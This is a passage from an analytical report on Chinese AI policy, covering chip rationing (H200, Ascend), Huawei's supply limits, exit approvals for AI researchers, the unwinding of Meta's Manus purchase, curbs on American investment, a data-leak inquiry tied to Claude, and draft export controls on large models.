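Reports of Beijing's approvals name only four of the seven leading developers, omitting Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai. This is weak evidence that officials wanted to exclude them. Z.ai has been on an American trade blacklist since January 2025, so it could hardly have bought H200s legally whatever Beijing decided. Other companies had joined a queue by late January, and the July report named three companies only as examples.

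Commercial size alone can explain why officials approved ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which run the largest clouds and apps and had the money to order chips in bulk. DeepSeek was much smaller and had not yet raised outside money, but officials approved it within days of the other three. This is the best evidence in the chip reports that Beijing gives DeepSeek special weight. It is not evidence of a single champion, because the same officials approved three of DeepSeek's rivals, and no report names DeepSeek among the companies that have received H200s.

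The deliveries look more like equal rationing than an effort to favour one developer. 10,000 H200s could perform about 2.7×10^25 operations, or eight times what DeepSeek's V3 needed, on the assumptions used earlier for the Zhengzhou node (35% utilisation for 90 days). That is enough for a serious training run, but far below the largest American ones. If the state had wanted one developer to catch up quickly, giving it all the chips would have worked better.

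A weaker Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, may matter more because of the number ordered. In September 2026 MIIT asked companies including ByteDance and Alibaba how many they planned to buy, and told some that it intended to approve the purchases, according to two people cited in Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million. At list price, the orders were worth over $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 a card. If the cards are delivered, developers could use them to answer users' questions and free better chips for training, and the three largest companies would again benefit first.

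### What moving to Ascend costs

Developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips mostly turn to Huawei's Ascend line, and they first have to adapt their software. A model's code relies on kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as multiplying matrices on a particular chip. Nvidia's customers have spent nearly two decades refining kernels for its CUDA platform. A team moving to Huawei's platform, CANN, has to find equivalent kernels, write the missing ones and check that the results agree, since small numerical differences can build up over weeks and spoil a training run.

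Unstable clusters also waste training time. When a card or connection fails, the whole run usually stops and restarts from the last saved copy of the model. A cluster that ran for four hours between failures and took half an hour to recover would lose about 11% of its time, plus any time spent repeating work done since the last save.

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, officials encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips for its next model, according to people cited by the Financial Times that August. The chips were reportedly unstable, the connections between them were slow, and the software was worse than Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but the company still could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept trying to use Ascend for inference. DeepSeek has not confirmed the account. If it is accurate, official encouragement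 delayed work at the company officials most wanted to showcase.

Huawei had already shown that a team with enough expertise could train models on its Ascend chips. In a May 2025 paper, its engineers described training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascend processors. Even though they worked for the chips' maker, they initially used only 18.9% of the chips' theoretical speed, which they later raised to 30%. In January 2026 Z.ai released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. The American blacklist gave Z.ai a strong reason to try this. But training an image model with about 16 billion weights is a much smaller task than training a frontier language model.

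By June 2026, more Chinese laboratories were experimenting with domestic chips for training, but Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, still knew of no top Chinese model pre-trained on them. DeepSeek's reported order for 160,000 Ascend cards suggests that the company expects this to change.

Import limits also change how Huawei's and Nvidia's chips compare on price. Huawei now quotes more than 250,000 yuan for an Ascend 950DT, according to sources cited in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). An eight-card Nvidia H200 server cost over 6 million yuan on the mainland by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier.

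| Card | Rated 8-bit speed (10^15 operations a second) | Price per card (yuan) | Speed per million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, at Nvidia's planned price for China | 2.0 | 181,000 | 11 |
| H200, in a server on the mainland | 2.0 | 750,000 | 2.7 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1.0 | 250,000 | 4.0 |

The comparison is rough because the server price includes other parts and rated speed doesn't reflect Huawei's weaker software. But it suggests that a developer free to import H200s would get nearly three times as much speed for its money as from Ascend, and that scarcity on the mainland has made Ascend the better value there. Beijing's limits therefore work partly like a tariff that developers pay to Chinese chipmakers.

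### Who gets Huawei's chips

Huawei cannot make enough Ascend AI chips. Its Ascend 910C had sold out by August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China, but Nvidia's H200 supply gap* (Liang, 2026). In September the company said it could not fully meet domestic demand and was limiting exports (Компьютерное Обозрение, *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь*, 2026, citing Reuters). Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, says Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, though the company admits that Nvidia's share is hard to measure (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Huawei can lead the market despite a severe shortage because Nvidia, which still had 55% of it in 2025, has since sold very little in China.

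The bottleneck is in manufacturing and memory. SMIC, the contract manufacturer that makes Huawei's processors, was running at 98% of capacity in November 2026, and buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips, according to a Maybank analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is also scarce, and the shortage helped push up the 950DT's price by 20–50% in two months. At the new price, 160,000 cards would cost DeepSeek roughly 7 billion to 13 billion yuan more.

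Bloomberg reported in September 2025, citing people familiar with the plans, that Huawei aimed to produce up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. DeepSeek's order would take between 10% and 20% of that output, depending on whether each card carries one die or two.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that shortages had led the government to intervene in how SMIC distributed its output, with priority for Huawei. This puts other chip designers, such as Cambricon, at a disadvantage. There is no comparable report of officials deciding which AI developers get Huawei's finished cards. Huawei may allocate them by contract, price and order date. But Huawei depends on the state for its priority at SMIC, so it would find it hard to refuse if a ministry asked it to serve one customer first, and such a request might not become public.

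Huawei has commercial reasons to supply many developers. It wants Ascend to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026), and each developer that adapts its code makes the platform more useful to the next. Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would make CANN open source, which lets smaller laboratories reuse others' work. A domestic supplier that American rules cannot cut off could therefore keep several Chinese model lines going, but a flaw in Huawei's software or production problems at SMIC would slow them all. Huawei is also not neutral, because it trains its own Pangu models and competes with Alibaba and Tencent in cloud services.

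During a shortage, though, companies that can pay early and wait have the advantage. Alibaba and Baidu also design their own AI chips, which gives them a second source. The Maybank analyst thought Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba were best placed, and Moonshot and MiniMax the most exposed, because the start-ups would have to rent computing power from their rivals. DeepSeek has more money than either start-up, but it still reportedly limited its free users in November to save computing power (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). Moonshot's position is the most delicate because, if it cannot get its own chips, one of the obvious places to rent them is Alibaba, a competitor that is also a major shareholder in Moonshot.

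## Travel limits on leading AI researchers and executives

Since early 2025, Chinese officials have increasingly limited where leading AI researchers and executives may travel. They first advised against trips to the United States. By 2026 they reportedly required some staff at private companies to get approval before any trip abroad, and later extended this requirement to some employees' families. The State Council has also published rules that let ministries bar people who breach technology-export law from leaving China. The list of people who need approval is secret, and nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from anonymous sources.

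### From advice to approval

On 28 February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) reports that officials wanted executives in AI and robotics to visit the US and its allies only when absolutely necessary. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and afterwards describe to officials what they had done and whom they had met. Officials feared that travellers would give away secrets, or that a foreign government would detain one as a bargaining chip. Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, in 2018 at Washington's request.

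The Journal's sources said Liang Wenfeng had declined an invitation to the Paris AI summit that month, and the founder of another major start-up had cancelled a 2024 trip to the United States on Beijing's instructions. Only the second case clearly shows official pressure, since Liang rarely appears in public anyway. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* adds that officials did not ban travel outright and that they issued the instructions in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang. All the leading developers except Tencent are based in those places.

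In March 2025 The Information reported that Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, was holding the passports of important DeepSeek employees, especially in research and development, so that they could not go abroad without approval (NDTV relayed the report). According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, it was unclear whether the company or the government had ordered this, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected. China's Passport Law forbids unlawfully withholding passports, so a private company would probably need its employees' consent or an official instruction to hold them.

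On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had begun requiring some people at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval for overseas travel. The requirement applied to those whose advanced AI work the agencies considered strategically important (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). It was stricter than the 2025 advice, which had concerned travel to the United States and its allies and which executives could apparently ignore at their own risk. The new policy covered overseas travel in general and let officials block trips. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Ghosh, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). Bloomberg later dated the first restrictions to the beginning of 2026.

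The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that companies across the industry were asking top researchers to hand over their passports. It attributed this to Bloomberg, but Bloomberg's opening paragraphs and Reuters' summary mention only travel approvals. The Next Web also misdated DeepSeek's passport case by a year, so its account is weak evidence that the practice has spread.

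On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Two of its sources said that agencies had already told several specialists about the family requirement, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary that quotes the report at length. The people affected included well-known start-up founders, and officials planned to add more names. According to 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), Bloomberg stressed that this was not a blanket travel ban and that the family requirement might not apply to everyone listed.

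One executive's experience suggests that practice varies. A manager at a well-known Chinese AI chip company told Sing Tao Daily (*中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批*, 2026) that he and other staff with access to secrets had been restricted for several years and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. But his wife and children could travel, and his children could apply to study abroad. He is also anonymous, but Sing Tao interviewed him directly, so his account separately supports the claim that officials restrict private-sector staff.

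### What the published rules allow

The State Council published new exit and entry rules on 31 July 2026, and they took effect on 15 September, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Many of the 19 articles cover matters such as travel warnings, false visa applications and immigration agents. The most important provision for AI developers is one sentence in Article 4, available in English in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). It allows the commerce ministry or another central department to bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they breach export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security.

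Officials said they added this ground because some citizens had gone abroad and illegally transferred technology, according to a translated question-and-answer document carried by Zhitongcaijing (2026). The wording covers breaches that "may" endanger security, so officials need not show actual harm. Article 4 limits two other kinds of exit ban to between six months and three years, but sets no time limit for technology cases.

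Under Article 6, the department that imposes a ban must notify the person in writing of the facts, reasons and legal basis, and of how to challenge the decision. It may withhold this notice if notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Officials who regard frontier AI as a national security matter could use that exception often.

People can also easily export technology without meaning to. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, advise companies to consider whether an employee could transfer controlled technology through a conversation, remote access to a server or a laptop carried abroad. They recommend particular care when a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor. A researcher who explained an unpublished training method to a foreign laboratory might therefore risk a ban if the method fell under China's export controls.

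Commentators disagree about how these rules relate to the secret list. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) describes them as the legal basis for the wider restrictions that followed. The lawyers Song and Guan argue that the rules create no new system of exit approvals, do not allow exit bans based solely on someone's job or employer, and do not automatically extend restrictions to relatives. The text of the rules supports the lawyers' reading. Article 4 applies only to people who have breached a rule, so it would not cover a researcher who has done nothing wrong or that researcher's child.

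The National People's Congress' *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), in force since July 2013, already lets central government departments bar a citizen from leaving if they believe the departure may endanger national security or interests. In March 2026, before the State Council issued the new rules, authorities reportedly barred the chief executive of the AI start-up Manus from leaving while they reviewed its sale to Meta, a deal that had heightened official concern about losing technology. *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), by the Japanese export-control association CISTEC, cites this case and concludes that Article 4 of the new rules gives such bans a clearer legal basis.

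The rules alarmed many people outside the AI industry. The CAC tried to reassure them that the measures targeted illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials could define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily, and that outsiders would have to wait for actual cases to learn how officials used the rules.

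### How the secret list seems to work

The reports suggest that a government agency lists people whose work it considers strategically important and tells them they need to apply for approval before each trip. Bloomberg refers only to "relevant authorities", so it is not known which agency or agencies keep the list and approve trips. The criteria and the usual waiting time are also unknown.

| | Published exit-ban rule | Reported approval list |
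|---|---|---|
| People covered | Citizens who breach export-control or technology-trade rules | People in AI and chips whose work officials consider strategic, and some of their families |
| Breach required | Yes | None mentioned |
| Who decides | The commerce ministry or another central department | Unnamed authorities |
| How the person learns | Written notice, except in national security and criminal cases | Agencies tell the people affected |
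| Way to challenge a decision | The written notice must explain it | None reported |
| Evidence | Official text | Anonymous sources |

The most likely legal basis for the list is China's Law on Guarding State Secrets. The law requires staff with access to state secrets to get approval before going abroad, and it continues to restrict their travel and employment for a period after they leave the job. The chip executive who spoke to Sing Tao used the standard term for such staff. If officials classify some of a developer's research as a state secret, they can apply these rules to a private company without a new law. None of the reports confirms that they have done so at DeepSeek or Alibaba.

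Officials could enforce a refusal by sending the person's name to the immigration authorities, who would stop them at the border, or the employer could keep the passport. Song and Guan stress that the two differ in law, because an employer's refusal is an internal matter until a competent authority formally imposes a ban. The result is much the same for the researcher, but if only the employer has refused, there may be no official decision to challenge.

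In other kinds of cases, people often learn of an exit ban only when they try to travel, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), reposted from Canada's Globe and Mail. The human rights group Safeguard Defenders counted some 136,000 court verdicts imposing exit bans in 2025, after a tenfold increase in five years. Exit bans have become routine in China, but the count is of little use for judging their role in AI, because ministries, not courts, would normally impose the bans discussed here.

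### An old practice in private companies

China has long restricted travel by people in sensitive posts. Government officials and managers of state-owned enterprises often need their organisation's approval for private trips, and may have to hand in their passports. Some must also report when a spouse or child moves abroad. According to 吳, similar limits have applied to nuclear scientists and key university researchers, and sometimes to their families.

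Applying such limits to the staff of private technology companies is new. Managers at state-owned enterprises usually know about these restrictions before taking the job, and may have been appointed by the Party. An engineer who joined DeepSeek in 2023, by contrast, chose a small private company with no outside investors. Officials extended the system because the people they most want to keep now work at private companies. Bloomberg noted that much of China's AI elite has emerged since ChatGPT appeared, mainly at large technology companies and private start-ups.

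Limits on relatives make the older system's purpose clearer, because a researcher whose spouse and children remain in China has a strong reason to return from an approved trip. 吳 reports speculation that the authorities want to prevent whole families from leaving for good, though the stated aim is to stop technology from leaking through people close to key staff.

### Effects on the number of developers

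Travel limits make it harder for a frontier lineage to leave China. A founder could still register a company in Singapore, but it would be of little use for training frontier models if the founder and core researchers could not move there. A foreign competitor would also struggle to hire a whole team away. The limits therefore help preserve the number of lineages in China, though bankruptcies and mergers could still reduce it.

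Travel limits also keep some knowledge in China, mainly what developers leave out of their publications, such as failed experiments, methods for preparing data, and the small engineering decisions that keep a large training run stable. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish their models' weights and detailed technical papers, so foreign laboratories can already learn a lot from them without hiring their researchers.

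Researchers can still take what they know to another Chinese company. Luo Fuli, who worked on DeepSeek's earlier models, joined the phone maker Xiaomi in 2025 to lead work on its models. If researchers can't join foreign employers, more of those who leave one Chinese developer will go to another, which helps weaker developers catch up and makes it easier to start new ones. Wealthy companies such as ByteDance and Tencent would gain most because they can outbid start-ups.

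Officials may have limited moves between Chinese companies in one case. Noqta (2026), a Tunisian website, relayed a claim that authorities in Zhejiang had told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek. If this is true, they favoured DeepSeek over competitors that wanted its staff. But the claim is second-hand, and the published rules do not restrict such moves. Wider use of state-secrets rules would be a greater threat to them, because those rules can restrict a person's next job as well as their travel.

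### Whether researchers leave early or stay away

According to Bloomberg's analysis, the policy could force ambitious Chinese specialists to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. A student who has not yet worked on a sensitive project can still leave, but may be on the list after a few years at a leading developer. The limits therefore give the most internationally minded graduates a reason to go before officials consider them important. Chinese researchers already abroad who return to a senior job may not be able to leave freely again.

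Chinese AI companies also rely on founders and senior researchers who have studied or worked abroad. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before founding Moonshot in China. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance in early 2025, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist that December. Wu and Yao both accepted these jobs before Bloomberg reported the travel approval requirement, so it is too early to know whether researchers like them will keep coming.

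China depends less on returnees than it used to. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied the researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. The think tank MacroPolo, which tracked researchers with papers at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, found that 28% of the top fifth of AI researchers worked in China in 2022, up from 11% in 2019. But 47% of the top fifth in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, so many Chinese-educated researchers were still working elsewhere.

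Migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to the most recent figure, which The Next Web cites from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. This suggests that more people are staying where they are, but the figure covers migration from all countries, not only China, and most of the period came before any of the reported travel limits. American visa policy and better jobs in other countries may explain much of the fall.

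No published data yet show how exit approvals have affected departures or returns. Conference attendance could be an early sign. This year's NeurIPS meeting opens in Sydney on 6 December, with additional sites in Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). All three cities are in the United States or allied countries, which officials advised executives to avoid in 2025. But a fall in Chinese attendance would be hard to interpret, because visa problems and travel costs also keep people away. The number of Chinese papers would be a poor substitute, since a listed researcher can publish without travelling and have a junior co-author present the work.

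### Do the limits favour one company?

There is no evidence in the reports that officials use exit approvals to favour one developer. Bloomberg named Alibaba and DeepSeek among the private firms affected, and its September report covered founders and executives at several start-ups and strategic companies. No report identifies ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot, MiniMax or Z.ai as exempt, or confirms that all of them have staff on the list. Officials seem to choose individuals by the importance of their work, which would cover senior people at every leading developer.

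The same travel rule can burden some companies more than others. DeepSeek can distribute its models worldwide from Hangzhou by publishing their weights. MiniMax earns most of its revenue outside mainland China, and ByteDance runs research teams in the United States and Singapore, so both have more need to send senior people abroad. If approval is slow, they could lose a customer or have to delay joint work with a foreign office.

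The power to approve travel also gives officials personal influence over founders. A ministry that wanted a developer to use Huawei's chips or accept a state investor could delay the founder's next trip, or a family holiday, without giving a reason. There is no public evidence that any ministry has done this, but a founder treated this way would have good reason to keep quiet, since the same officials would decide on the next application.

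## Limits on foreign investors, buyers and users

Chinese officials use exit approvals to keep researchers in the country and other controls to keep the researchers' companies and technology there. In April 2026 they ordered Meta to undo its roughly $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent company. Leading developers reportedly now need approval before they take American money. In October the government proposed requiring export licences for the strongest models, but the proposal would leave foreigners free to use those models online and give open-weight releases near-automatic approval.

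| Control | Legal basis | Trigger | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security review of foreign investment | Foreign Investment Law and the 2021 review Measures | A foreign investor gains control of a company in a sensitive field | Office led by the NDRC and the commerce ministry | In force, used against Meta |
| Approval for American investment | None made public | A leading AI company wants to accept American money | Unnamed authorities | Press reports only |
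| Export licences for AI technology | Foreign Trade Law and technology trade regulations | A company transfers a listed technology abroad | Commerce and science ministries | Draft |
| Export registration | The same | The same | Nobody: the company only informs the commerce ministry | In force since 16 October 2026 |
| Inquiry into data sent to Claude | Data security rules | Suspected leak of users' data to an American company | CAC | Press reports only |

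### Manus moves to Singapore and joins Meta

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Chambers' legal analysis *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* traces its history. Its founder, Xiao Hong, started a software company in Wuhan around 2015. Engineers built the early version of Manus at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, which was founded in April 2022. Xiao still owned 28% of that company in early 2025. A Singapore company, also called Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2023.

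Manus opened to invited users in March 2025. That spring the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment and took a board seat. In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and laid off staff in China. By December it had annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million and 105 employees, none of whom, it said, were in China. It announced on 29 December that it was joining Meta. Neither company disclosed the purchase price, which press reports put at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion.

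On 8 January 2026, the commerce ministry said it would check the deal against Chinese rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border mergers. In March, officials called Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then barred both from leaving the country, according to Reuters' sources cited by Quartz (2026). Meta said that month that the deal was legal and that it expected a good outcome.

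On 27 April, the NDRC announced that it had prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to cancel it. The full order, as relayed in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), is one sentence long and gives no reasons.

Meta complied slowly. In June it cut Manus off from its internal systems while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) relayed a report that Tencent and the venture firms HSG and ZhenFund were joining a $2 billion buyback, and that Manus might become a joint venture incorporated in China. In August Manus told some users to save their work because it would delete data they had created since the day of the sale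 (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). By early September Manus was independent again under its founders (*Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, TechNode, 2026). Chambers doubts that anyone can fully reverse such a deal, since the two companies had already combined teams and shared data.

### How the review reached a Singapore company

*The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that the review works much like those of the American committee that screens foreign takeovers. A foreign investor has to file before it invests in defence-related businesses, or before it gains control of a company in another important field, such as key technologies or internet services. Owning more than half the shares counts as control, and so does a smaller stake that gives the investor material influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or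 technology. Officials have 15 working days for a preliminary review, 30 for a general one and 60 for a special one. A full review can therefore take 105 working days, or about five months, and officials can extend it.

Reviewers can clear the investment, with or without conditions, or prohibit it. The parties can't appeal to a court or a higher agency, but they can consult officials beforehand and change or withdraw their plan during the review. Chambers infers that a prohibition usually follows failed negotiations. That is plausible for Manus, given the January announcement and the founders' meetings in March, but the order does not mention any talks.

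An American company had bought a Singaporean one, so officials also had to explain why Chinese law applied. The Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China made "directly or indirectly". Chambers notes that the order refers to the Manus "project" and not to shares in a company. On this reading, officials treated the research in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as a single matter. Zhou similarly concludes that regulators look at where a company's technology, data and people came from. Officials have published no test for how much of a connection to China is enough.

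The same reasoning would apply to the leading developers. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have parent companies registered in the Cayman Islands, but a foreign buyer that acquired one of those parents would gain control of research teams in China. The Measures also cover stock exchange purchases that affect national security, so a foreign buyer could not avoid them by buying DeepSeek shares after its planned listing.

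The lawyers differ over why officials acted. Zhou thinks they were worried about the export of agent technology, the loss of data and staff, an apparent attempt to avoid Chinese regulation, and help for an American competitor. Chambers is more cautious about the legal side. Officials listed several laws in January but applied only the security review. The AI interfaces covered by the existing catalogue of controlled technologies are mainly those designed for Chinese and China's minority languages, so it is hard to tell whether Manus broke any export rule.

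The order could work because officials had power over people in China, including the two founders, even though Meta and the Singapore company were largely out of their reach. Meta also earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, which gave it another reason to comply.

According to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), this was the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal. Manus had no frontier model of its own to protect. At launch, it ran on Anthropic's Claude and fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen. If officials were willing to undo the sale of a company that built on other developers' models, they would almost certainly block the sale of DeepSeek or Moonshot.

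### Limits on American money

Bloomberg reported on 24 April, three days before the order, that China would curb American investment in technology companies because of the Meta deal. Moonshot, ByteDance and StepFun, a Shanghai start-up that also trains large models, would need government approval before accepting such investment, according to InternetUA's *Meta має намір розірвати угоду з Manus на 2 мільярди доларів* (2026). InternetUA also relayed a September Bloomberg report that Beijing had taken steps to limit American investment in companies with sensitive technology. Officials do not appear to have published a rule, so the requirement probably works through window guidance.

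The reported requirement would go further than the security review, which depends on whether the investor gains control. An American fund buying 3% of Moonshot, with no board seat or special rights, would not normally have to file for a review, but Moonshot would still need permission to take the money.

The United States had already restricted much of this investment. Since January 2025, its rules have barred American investors from many deals with Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, about three times what DeepSeek's V3 needed. Most purchases of publicly traded shares are exempt. A frontier start-up would therefore have struggled to raise American venture capital in 2026 even if Beijing had not intervened.

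China's securities regulator has also tightened its treatment of "red-chip" structures, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). In a red-chip structure, an offshore holding company owns the Chinese business and sells its own shares to investors, usually before a listing in Hong Kong or New York. Foreign venture funds like the arrangement because they can buy and sell the shares outside China's currency controls, so a start-up that has to keep its parent company on the mainland is less attractive to them.

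The strongest start-ups have not become dependent on the state, although losing foreign investors could have that effect. Liang and private companies supplied about four-fifths of the money in DeepSeek's two rounds, and Z.ai and MiniMax can sell shares to foreigners in Hong Kong. Moonshot is at greater risk because it has not yet gone public and is on the reported list. If private Chinese investors lost interest in AI, a company in its position would have few sources of funding besides state funds and the internet groups.

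Losing foreign buyers may matter more than losing foreign investment. Venture funds invest in the hope of selling their stakes later, and Zhou warns founders and investors not to count on selling to an overseas technology company. The remaining options are a stock-market listing or a sale to a Chinese company. Few Chinese companies could afford a frontier developer, and the obvious candidates, such as Alibaba and Tencent, train frontier models themselves. The limits therefore protect Chinese developers from foreign takeover but make a struggling developer more likely to be bought by a domestic rival.

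### The inquiry into data sent to Claude

The CAC has also been looking into data that developers may have sent abroad themselves. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a report accusing several Chinese companies of misusing Claude. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed users' conversations with the two companies' chatbots to Claude without telling the users.

| Company | Requests alleged by Anthropic | Period | Average per day |
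|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July 2026 | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | About 860,000 |

Anthropic said the requests contained names, email addresses and company information from hundreds of users in at least twelve languages. It also accused Moonshot of training on Claude's answers, a form of distillation.

Twelve days later, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the CAC was investigating both companies. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, CAC staff had visited their offices and questioned executives and employees to assess how serious the leak was. Officials reportedly feared that military, police and company data had reached an American firm, in breach of Chinese data security rules. The regulator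 had called in executives from several leading laboratories but was focusing on these two.

Anthropic competes with both companies and had an interest in making the accusation. It can count the requests that reached its own systems, but it has to infer who sent them and why. The CAC has better access to the facts because it can inspect the Chinese companies' records. The September reports describe an inquiry in progress and mention no finding or penalty.

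Anthropic also accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, but the inquiry did not focus on that campaign, according to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026). This suggests that the CAC objects more to Chinese users' data leaving the country than to Chinese developers learning from an American model. If the CAC forbade developers to send users' conversations to Claude, they could still send it their own questions.

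The inquiry also gives mixed evidence on whether DeepSeek has official protection. The CAC investigated the company even though the national AI fund had owned a stake in it since the summer. But the state-linked institutions that joined DeepSeek's October round evidently did not expect the inquiry to do the company lasting harm.

### From the July talks to the October draft

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Officials had not announced a decision. A broad restriction would have cut off foreign customers who use the best Chinese models through an app or API.

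The government's published proposal of 16 October is narrower. In MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the commerce and science ministries propose to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. Companies would be barred from exporting the 14 prohibited technologies and would need a licence to export the 26 restricted ones, according to Xinhua.

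The most important restricted item for frontier developers is the large model. A model would fall under it if any one of three conditions applied, according to a reading of the draft's annex in Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026):

- The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, another word for weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

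Few Chinese models from 2025 would have met the first two conditions. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters and used about a thirtieth of the required training operations. The ranking condition can cover strong models that are cheap to train, which DeepSeek is known for.

Rankings also change constantly. A model in the top ten in March could be out of it by June, so its developer might avoid the ordinary licence by waiting. Public leaderboards rank models differently, and a developer planning a release can't be sure what its competitors will publish that week. Token Runner could not determine which companies' models would be covered, and the ministry named none.

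The draft also restricts advanced agents, the design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, and the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 cards. The thresholds for agents include breaking a task into at least 20 steps and using at least 200 tools. If Manus is advanced enough to meet them, the new catalogue would fill the gap that Chambers found in the old one. The draft would ban outright the export of systems that write and alter malicious code, and of models that are trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class under its Data Security Law, and then offered as a service.

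Foreign access to a restricted model is treated very differently depending on the route. In answers to reporters, the commerce ministry's spokesperson explained how each route is treated.

| Route to the foreign user | Treatment of a restricted model |
|---|---|
| Website, app, programming interface or online software | Outside the controls |
| Small version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
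| Technology already published openly | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Installed on the developer's own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Other installation on servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The ministries had not published a final catalogue by 28 October, when Token Runner checked, so the licences were still a proposal. The temporary registration duty, however, has been binding since 16 October. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreign entity become its owner or controller. When registering, it must tell the commerce ministry who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. A company selling itself to a foreign buyer, as Manus did, would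 now have to register first if it held any listed technology.

DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered for open releases and overseas licensing. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, announced this on 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day. The article calls the registration an approval, but a company that registers is only notifying the ministry.

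### What a release licence would change

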